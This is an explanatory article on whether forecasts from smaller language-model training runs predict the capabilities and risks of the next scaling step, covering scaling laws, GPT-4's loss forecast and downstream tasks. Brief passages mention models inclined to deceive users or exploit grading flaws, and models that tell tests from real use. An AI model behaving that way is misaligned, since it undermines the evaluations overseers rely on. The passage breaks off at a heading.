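# Whether smaller scaling steps predict the risks of the next step in AI

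## What a scaling step is and what it would have to predict

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, computer code and other output after training on very large collections of examples. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them in succession. A scaling step is the move from one model to a more strongly trained successor, whether the extra strength comes from more computation, more data or better methods. Developers can study each model before they train the next, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether a run of harmless models is any evidence that the next will be harmless, and whether earlier models would show any warning signs of a dangerous one.

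### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds text to the network, which assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes in facts or skills. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers find out what a new model can do only by testing it once it exists.

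Pretraining loss is the usual yardstick for this stage: the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. If the test text has N tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −(1/N) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the probability were always one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39. Many researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In these two cases, perplexity is 2 and 4, the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as unsure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this one process produces.

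Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything done after that to make the model useful for particular work. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on selected examples. Training on human feedback uses people's preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and strengthens the behaviour that led to successful attempts. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of post-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ considerably by the time people use them.

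### What grows in a step

The simplest scaling step increases both the size of the model and the amount of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens therefore quadruples the compute.

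For years, most gains came this way. Since the start of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes a step of this newer kind. In reinforcement learning, the company increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten, and saw that more compute improved performance, as it had in pretraining.

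A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses when it runs. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) compares early reasoning models, which stopped improving once their reasoning grew longer than anything in training, with some recent ones that keep improving well past that point. If a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task still improves with a million, a safety test run at 100,000 tokens understates what a user who can pay for more could get out of it. Tillman thinks this makes it much harder to test for dangerous abilities.

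Scaling steps come in no standard size, and no single number measures them. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and many used far less (reported by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On the same chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) infers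 that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The code sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration could be an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Either way, a developer who watched only the loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have missed most of what changed.

### A decision that comes round again

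Developers decide how much further to scale one step at a time, looking at the result of each step before deciding on the next. Before the launch of o3 and o4-mini, for example, OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed test results and concluded that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Its next models would need the same review. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risk as their models become more capable. Pachocki would extend this practice across the industry by having developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

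A sequence of decisions like this lets a developer learn between steps, which a single leap would not, but each source of evidence has a drawback. The developer can train a series of small models with the exact recipe it intends for the large one, but they will be too weak to do anything dangerous, so it can't observe how the danger increases with scale. Its previous flagship model is much closer in ability to the next one and has a record of real use, but the recipe has usually changed since then. Snapshots from partway through the new training run share the recipe and are close in ability, but by the time they are available, the developer has already made most of the decision.

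### The chain of premises

Suppose a developer has studied its present models, found them safe, and concludes that the next will be safe too. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The developer can predict the next model's pretraining loss from models it already has.
2. That loss fixes how well the next model will perform on particular tasks.
3. The tasks in the tests capture the abilities that could do serious harm.
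4. The developer makes the next model in the same way as the models it studied.
5. Behaviour carries over as well as ability.

The prediction of loss has the best support. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs, have often forecast it well, including for GPT-4. Predicting task performance from loss is less reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that researchers can predict overall loss before training, but that the same kind of extrapolation fails for individual capabilities because of abrupt transitions. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A developer that changes its data between models cannot rely on this finding,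 so premise 2 partly depends on premise 4. Premise 4 is already doubtful if the last few steps came largely from new kinds of post-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, with no further fall in loss.

Premise 5 concerns a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. A capability is something a model can do when asked. A tendency is something it is inclined to do in given circumstances, such as deceive its user or exploit a flaw in how a task is graded. We cannot tell from exam scores whether a model that can break into a computer system would do so unasked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so observing them in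 tests is of limited help.

The inference fails if any one of the five premises is false. Even modest doubts about each premise add up. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all five held would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If a premise fails, the next model may still be safe, but the earlier models are no longer a reason to think so, and the developer has to learn from the new model itself after training it.

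Some arguments don't need all of these premises. An argument that the next model will be too weak to do serious harm doesn't need premise 5, because the model's tendencies would hardly matter. Premise 5 matters most when the claim is that the model will be powerful but well behaved. Someone who forecasts test scores directly from the size of the training run doesn't need to predict loss first, but still has to show that the tests are the right ones.

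### Gradual, predicted, predictable, noticed

Much of the argument about scaling conflates four claims that aren't always true together. A change is gradual if each model differs only a little from the next. It was predicted if somebody stated it before the result was known. It was predictable if some method available at the time would have given the right answer, whether or not anyone used it. People noticed it in time if they found the new ability while they could still do something about it.

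*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also distinguishes explaining a failure afterwards from anticipating it. In its discussion of legal liability, the relevant question is whether anyone using an available and diligent method could have foreseen the harm, not just whether the designers did. By that standard, neither a developer's surprise nor a neat explanation after the event proves whether a change was predictable.

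Even a gradual change can be unforeseen if forecasters misjudge its rate. OpenAI's loss fell slowly for years, with no apparent leap on the chart before 2026, yet Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. His claim is sweeping and comes from a social media post, but the forecasting record gives it some support. CSET describes competitions with real money at stake, run by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which the forecasts made in 2021 fell far short of what language models achieved on certain tasks by 2022. The forecasts made a year later were much more accurate.

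Conversely, a sharp change can be predictable. On many hard benchmarks, small models score close to zero and a larger one then does well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the small models graded hints, measures how accuracy varies with the amount of help and the size of the model, and extrapolates to the large model with no hints. The median error in forecasting the largest model's score was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

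Noticing an ability is also separate from predicting it. Some time after developers had trained and tested their models, researchers found that simply asking a model to "think step by step" could make it much better at mathematics. This improvement involved no scaling step; the earlier tests had understated what the models could do. This can happen because, as CSET points out, a test can generally show that an ability is present, but not that it is absent. But an ability that nobody predicted may do no damage if the developer finds it in the first week of testing and holds the model back.

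### Three tests for a forecast

A forecast has to pass three tests before it can support a decision to take the next step.

Much of the evidence that capabilities grow predictably comes from analyses done after the results were known. For example, some abilities are called emergent because they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and extrapolation had not predicted them. Critics showed that some of these apparent jumps vanish under a smoother measure of performance. CSET points out that the critics devised those measures only after others had found the jumps, so it is unclear whether anyone could have picked the right measure in advance. A better test is to hold back the largest existing model and predict its performance from the others. This is still easier than forecasting a model that nobody has trained, because the researcher can try several methods and report the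 one that worked.

A forecast's error must be small compared with the safety margin, which is the distance between the forecast and the level at which the model would become dangerous. If a developer would demand stronger safeguards at a pass rate of 50 per cent on a test of hacking skill, and forecasts 40 per cent for its next model, its margin is ten points. A method with a median error of 4.3 points might be good enough, though half its errors will be larger than that. A method with a median error of 21 points is useless here. The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too high causes some delay, whereas one that is too low, as the 2021 forecasts were, lets the developer cross the threshold without knowing. Larger steps make an adequate margin harder to keep, since a single step may use up a margin that once lasted for several models.

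One test of a scaling prediction is whether it concerns the thing that causes harm. RAND had groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spend hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The model did not seem to help. CSET asks whether RAND could have used an easily measured, smoothly changing metric to predict the scale at which a future model would begin to help, and judges that building such a metric would not be straightforward. Even the direct trial took almost a year from GPT-4's release to design and carry out. Pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting the next token, is far quicker to measure and far easier to forecast. But that error does not itself harm anyone, so a forecast of loss bears on danger only if the remaining premises hold.

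## Predicting loss from smaller runs, and the forecast for GPT-4

Developers have tested the first of the five premises, that they can predict a model's pretraining loss in advance, more directly than the other four. Most forecasts start from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

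L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from existing runs. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "She opened the door and saw". A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as the model and its data grow.

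With a fixed amount of training compute, C ≈ 6ND, a developer can only add parameters by giving up tokens. The best split is the one at which αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because at that point one per cent more parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as one per cent fewer tokens raises it. If the developer always uses the best split, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is again the irreducible loss, and b equals −αβ/(α+β), which is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. If you subtract c from the loss and plot the result against compute on logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line, which you can extend to forecast the loss of a larger model.

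Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7, the reducible loss of a small model is 1.0, and the exponent b is −0.05. The small model's total loss is 2.7. With 10,000 times more compute, the reducible part is multiplied by 10,000^−0.05, or about 0.63, and the forecast is 2.33. If the true exponent is −0.055, the loss is 2.30. A ten per cent error in the exponent therefore changes the forecast by only about 0.03, even over a ten-thousandfold extrapolation. This is a large part of why loss is easier to predict than anything else about a model. A difference of 0.03 may still matter, since OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by less than that in an average year before the acceleration of 2026, although code is a different kind of text.

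### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about −0.05, so doubling compute lowered loss by three to four per cent. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end, but noted that it must eventually, since loss can't fall to zero.

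Their formula for compute had no irreducible term, which makes its exponent look very different from the one that follows from Hoffmann's formula. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the latter as about −0.18. That exponent describes how the reducible part of the loss falls, which is faster than the fall of the whole loss described by their exponent, so the two aren't interchangeable. With −0.18 in the example above, the reducible loss would shrink to 0.19 instead of 0.63.

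Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed, concluding that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the first rule gives a model roughly 830 times larger, trained on 12 times the data, while the second gives a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times the data.

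Developers had largely followed the first rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. To test the second rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had needed. Chinchilla beat all three larger models on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

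Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and Kaplan's to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so results taken partway through looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the method one step at a time, recording the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a.

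| Change to the method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the network's final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size, with no final fall in the learning rate | 0.50 |

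The learning-rate schedule, Hoffmann's suspect, accounted for very little. The other three changes closed nearly all of the gap.

Pearce and Song put more weight on how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a negligible share of a large model, but in a model with about ten million other parameters it is as big as the rest combined. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with small models and without embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

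The two accounts differ on how much each error contributed, but in both, the errors distort the results for small models much more than for large ones. Porian and colleagues found that better tuning lowered the loss considerably at small scales and barely at all at larger ones. A developer whose small models are badly tuned will therefore fit a line that is too steep and expect the large model to be better than it is.

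Chinchilla also showed that even an accurate loss forecast applies to only one training recipe. In 2021, someone could have accurately predicted the loss of a larger Gopher and still have underestimated how good a model the same compute could produce. Such a forecast gives no upper bound on the performance that a competitor, or the same developer a year later, will get from the same chips.

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares a newer version with Hoffmann's on a collection of training runs called Farseer. When both were fitted to the full collection, their errors at the farthest extrapolation were almost the same. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the newer formula's error was about a sixth of Hoffmann's. The choice of formula seems to matter most when few runs are available.

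### How far very small models can take a forecast

Lourie and colleagues think tuning was the main cause of the badly misleading results that led many researchers to conclude that scaling laws built on small models were unreliable. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 million and 134 million to make choices about the method, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test.

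They varied the number of hyperparameter settings tried at each model size. Hyperparameters are the choices a developer makes before training starts, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only at 256. With thorough tuning, the typical error on the 268-million-parameter model was about 0.0045 bits per character. Bits per character is the loss in base-2 logarithms, averaged over characters instead of tokens.

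How they counted parameters made little difference. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error of the loss forecast by 98 per cent, though it had hardly affected the best split between model size and data in Porian's experiments.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues also estimate the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent choices that really affect the result, and find that it falls towards one as models grow. In an idealised calculation, a search that takes 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters takes about 14 with one and nearly 900 with three. Small models need the longer searches, but each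 of their runs takes less compute. If data grows in step with size, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

This is good news for premise 1, but the extrapolation was short. From the largest fitted model to the test model, size grew eightfold and compute about 64-fold. Over longer distances, small errors compound, and Lourie and colleagues work out by how much in a simple case. Suppose the irreducible loss is known, so that the forecast is a straight line through K points on logarithmic axes. An error in the measurement at scale u_j shifts the forecast at the target scale u* by that error multiplied by

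h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average of the fitted scales on the logarithmic axis and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. The multiplier grows with the distance to the target, and it is largest for the points at either end of the fitted range.

Suppose there are four model sizes, each double the one before, with data growing in proportion. For a target three doublings beyond the largest, as in this experiment, a one per cent error in the largest model's reducible loss becomes a 1.6 per cent error in the forecast. For a target with 10,000 times the compute of the largest, it becomes about 2.7 per cent. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's reducible loss one per cent too high, the forecast for this second target is about 2.2 per cent too low, because the fitted line is again too steep.

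The irreducible loss isn't known either, and small models are a poor guide to it because their losses are still so far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. When they compared two network designs, the one that scaled better within the tested range looked likely to fall behind eventually if each design had its own estimated irreducible loss, but to stay ahead if both shared one. They advise trusting the law near the data and not choosing a design by its extrapolated final loss.

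Even hundreds of larger runs leave some doubt about the floor, or irreducible loss. Hoffmann's original fit put it at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to replicate that fit, led to a corrected value of 1.82. With the full sets of constants that Pearce and Song list, the losses from the two fits differ by about 0.05 for Chinchilla itself and by about 0.10 for a model with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as much data. The latter gap is over three times the effect of the ten per cent error in the exponent in the earlier example.

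### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI attempted a much longer extrapolation for GPT-4 and reported the result in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company's main motive was engineering. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI designed training methods to behave the same way at every scale and used small runs to check that they did.

OpenAI made two kinds of forecast. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI chose this measure because it had a lot of such code and because loss is less noisy than other scores. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, which relates loss L to compute C, to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the curve predicted the final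 loss "with high accuracy".

The second forecast was closer to something people care about: the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. Here the smaller models had used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI found that an average over problems followed an approximate power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = g·C^(−k)

with g and k positive. To see how this works, suppose the left-hand side is 2.3 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10 per cent, and k is 0.1. A thousand times more compute halves the figure to about 1.15, and the typical pass rate rises to about 32 per cent. The law applies to the average. On an individual problem, a larger model sometimes did worse.

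Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single problem that a small model never solves would make the average meaningless. Measuring a very low pass rate also takes a very large number of attempts. OpenAI therefore restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of tries. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets of difficulty by how well the smaller models had done. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training started.

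The report shows the results for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. For safety, that is less worrying than doing better than predicted. The error is still odd, because the easiest bucket is where OpenAI had the most successes by small models to base its prediction on. OpenAI does not explain the error in the report.

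The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of its tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so an extrapolation from the smaller models would have been wrong about even the direction of the change. OpenAI gives the case as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

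OpenAI made its two successful forecasts before it knew the results, which most studies of scaling laws do not do, and the ten-thousandfold jump is far larger than the one Lourie's team tested. But the forecasts were for only one model, and OpenAI announced them together with the outcome, so outsiders could not check when it made them or whether there had been other, less successful attempts. It gave no figure for the error in the predicted loss. Nobody else can repeat the fit, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, compute and training data, and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It also did not disclose how many small runs it needed or how thoroughly it tuned them.

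### What the forecast said about risk

None of the quantities OpenAI predicted measured danger. To find out what harm GPT-4 could do, the company relied on testing the model itself. It brought in more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to try to make the model misbehave. In one example, an early version of GPT-4 gave steps for making a dangerous chemical at home, while the version of 14 March 2023 refused. The two versions differed in their safety training, so a forecast of pretraining loss could not have distinguished them.

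The restriction to problems that every model sometimes solved is the more serious limit for premise 3. The method can predict how an existing skill will improve. It can't be applied to a skill of which the small models show no trace, and the 15 problems left out were the ones most likely to reveal such a skill. A dangerous ability might well look like this. If small models never manage to break into a well-defended computer system, their pass rate is zero at every size, and there is no line to extend. (Nobody has shown that dangerous abilities have to arrive this way, and a developer may be able to split the task into easier parts that small models sometimes manage.)

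The loss forecast can still serve as an alarm in safety work. If a run ends well below the predicted loss, the developer knows that something has changed and that its experience with earlier models may be a poor guide. A run that matches the forecast gives much weaker reassurance, because it shows only that the average error on the next token is what the developer expected.

OpenAI saw the forecasts as a beginning. It called the accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety, and said that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". It hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also committed the company to forecasting how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safety and security measures. The framework assigned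 this work to a dedicated team, which would report regularly to an internal safety group.

There is little public evidence that OpenAI carried out the plan to register predictions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later and partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, relies on testing each model against preset thresholds before release, much as OpenAI had done with o3 and o4-mini. Setting thresholds in advance is a useful constraint, but it doesn't require OpenAI to predict the scores.

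The original plan also covered only large training runs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning now let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Even if OpenAI had kept to the plan, some of its scaling steps since GPT-4 would have fallen outside it. OpenAI may well make such forecasts internally, but it does not appear to have published registered forecasts for any later model, so outsiders can't tell whether the methods that worked for GPT-4 kept working.

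## From loss to performance on particular tasks

A developer with a good loss forecast still has to turn it into a forecast of what the model can do. Researchers usually predict the loss from the planned compute, then convert that loss into a test score with a second formula fitted to smaller models.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three public text collections called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their second formula gives the error rate, meaning the share of questions a model gets wrong, as a function of the loss L:

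Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, while k and γ set how quickly errors become rarer as the loss falls. Suppose ε is 0.9, k is 4 and γ is 1. A loss of 3.0 then gives an error rate of 70 per cent, a loss of 2.5 gives 57 per cent and a loss of 2.0 gives 36 per cent. The first drop of 0.5 removes 13 points of error and the second removes 21. Mistakes in the loss forecast also matter more as models improve. If the forecast misses the loss by 0.03, the predicted error rate is off by about 0.6 points near a loss of 3.0, but by 1.6 points near 2.0.

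Other researchers use an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the second stage. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this version treats average loss as enough to predict performance on every task, which is a strong assumption.

Gadre and colleagues used their two formulas, and runs that together took a twentieth of the compute, to forecast how well their 6.9-billion-parameter models would perform. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

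| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible next sentence) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

The forecasts of the average were excellent, but most forecasts for single tasks were poor. Even forecasting the average accurately required a fairly large model in the fit. When the team left out the largest one, with 1.4 billion parameters, the error on RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. The team had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. OpenAI similarly left out coding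 problems that its small models never solved when it made its forecasts for GPT-4.

### What an average hides

Averages are easier to predict partly because errors cancel. If a forecaster missed each of 17 tasks by about 8 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the misses were independent, the average would be off by only about 8/√17, or 2 points. Averaging also smooths out sudden improvements, so if each task's score jumps at a different level of loss, the average rises fairly gradually.

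This smoothness is a drawback for safety because the average can hide a large jump on one dangerous task. Suppose that one of the 17 tasks is breaking into a computer system, and that a new model goes from never succeeding to succeeding 51 per cent of the time. If nothing else changes, the average rises by only three points. A developer could therefore forecast the average to within three points and still fail to predict that the model would be able to break into the system.

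However, some single tasks are easier to predict than averages across tasks. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found this for TriviaQA and Jeopardy, two quizzes in which the model writes a short factual answer. How hard prediction is depends on the test, and some of the difficulty comes from how researchers calculate the score.

### How a better model can get a question wrong

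Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the arithmetic of multiple-choice tests. They used twelve well-known benchmarks and five model families, none with a model larger than 13 billion parameters. A multiple-choice score comes out of four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
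2. Turn this back into a plain probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the options on offer, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Count the option with the largest share as the model's answer, and score 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For every question, the team measured the correlation between the result of each step and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means the score always rises with compute, and 0 means the two are unrelated. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 did not change the ranking of the models. At step 3, where the wrong options first enter the calculation, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40 per cent, and step 4 reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

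An invented question with four options, A to D, shows how this can happen. A is correct.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Probability of B | 1.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Probability of C and D together | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| A's share of the four options | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Option with the largest share | A | B | A |
| Score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

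The probability of the right answer, A, rises at every step, so a forecaster could predict it perfectly. But the medium model gets the question wrong, because it has learned that the answer should look something like A or B and, at this size, it gives B slightly more probability. To predict the model's score, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of B as well as that of A.

In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but only loosely. Across questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. The model is guaranteed to be right when the right answer's share of the probability is above one half, but below that, the share only weakly predicts whether the model is right.

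Using more questions doesn't solve this. Even over a thousand questions, the average probability of the wrong options isn't enough to work out how often a single wrong option had a higher probability than the right one. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit, doesn't help either, because the Brier score also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

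Their result explains a lot about multiple-choice tests, but it is about correlations with compute, not the size of a forecast's error. It also doesn't apply directly when a model writes a program or operates a computer, since those tasks have no fixed list of wrong options.

### Tasks that don't follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested its models, including those the team had left out of its average. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, performance improved smoothly and stayed close to the fitted formula. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

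- **Inverse:** performance gets worse as loss improves. The bet-judging task Hindsight Neglect behaved this way until GPT-4.
- **Nonmonotonic:** performance changes direction, for example rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** performance improves overall, but individual models are scattered widely around the trend.
- **Trendless:** performance has no visible relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** performance stays flat for a while and then climbs steeply, so that an S-shaped curve fits it better.

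Breakthrough curves are the most troubling for someone watching for a dangerous ability, because it is hard to tell from the flat part where the climb will begin. A developer could also misread inverse and nonmonotonic curves, taking a falling score as a sign that the danger is receding.

The difficulty of the tasks for such small models can't fully explain the irregular curves. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had a nonmonotonic curve even though it was among the 17 tasks that Gadre's team had kept because a small model could already do them.

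The shape of a curve also depends on how researchers measure the loss. Training losses aren't comparable between models with different training data, so researchers measure each model's loss on the same sample, called a validation set. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups lay on the same curve when the validation set was C4 text, but the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss when it was code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, changing the validation set reversed which training data looked better.

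Both comparisons used the same models and test scores. C4 consists of filtered English web pages, so a model trained on it is probably worse at predicting code than other models of similar general ability. It would therefore do better at everything else than its loss on code suggests. Anyone who uses loss to estimate danger has to decide what text to measure it on, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found no clear rule for choosing.

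They also compared Gadre's results with those of another team, which had used some of the same training data and ten of the same tasks but different model designs, prompts and test formats. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the other team's. One difference was that Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in the other team's, only because the other team's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

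The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and one group of models, so it isn't the probability that a new test will be predictable. A different selection of tasks could have given a very different number. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that their data came from two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better ways of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable. Even so, a developer can't assume that performance on a new test of dangerous ability will follow a smooth curve. It has to check, using models that already show some of the ability.

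### Equal loss, equal ability

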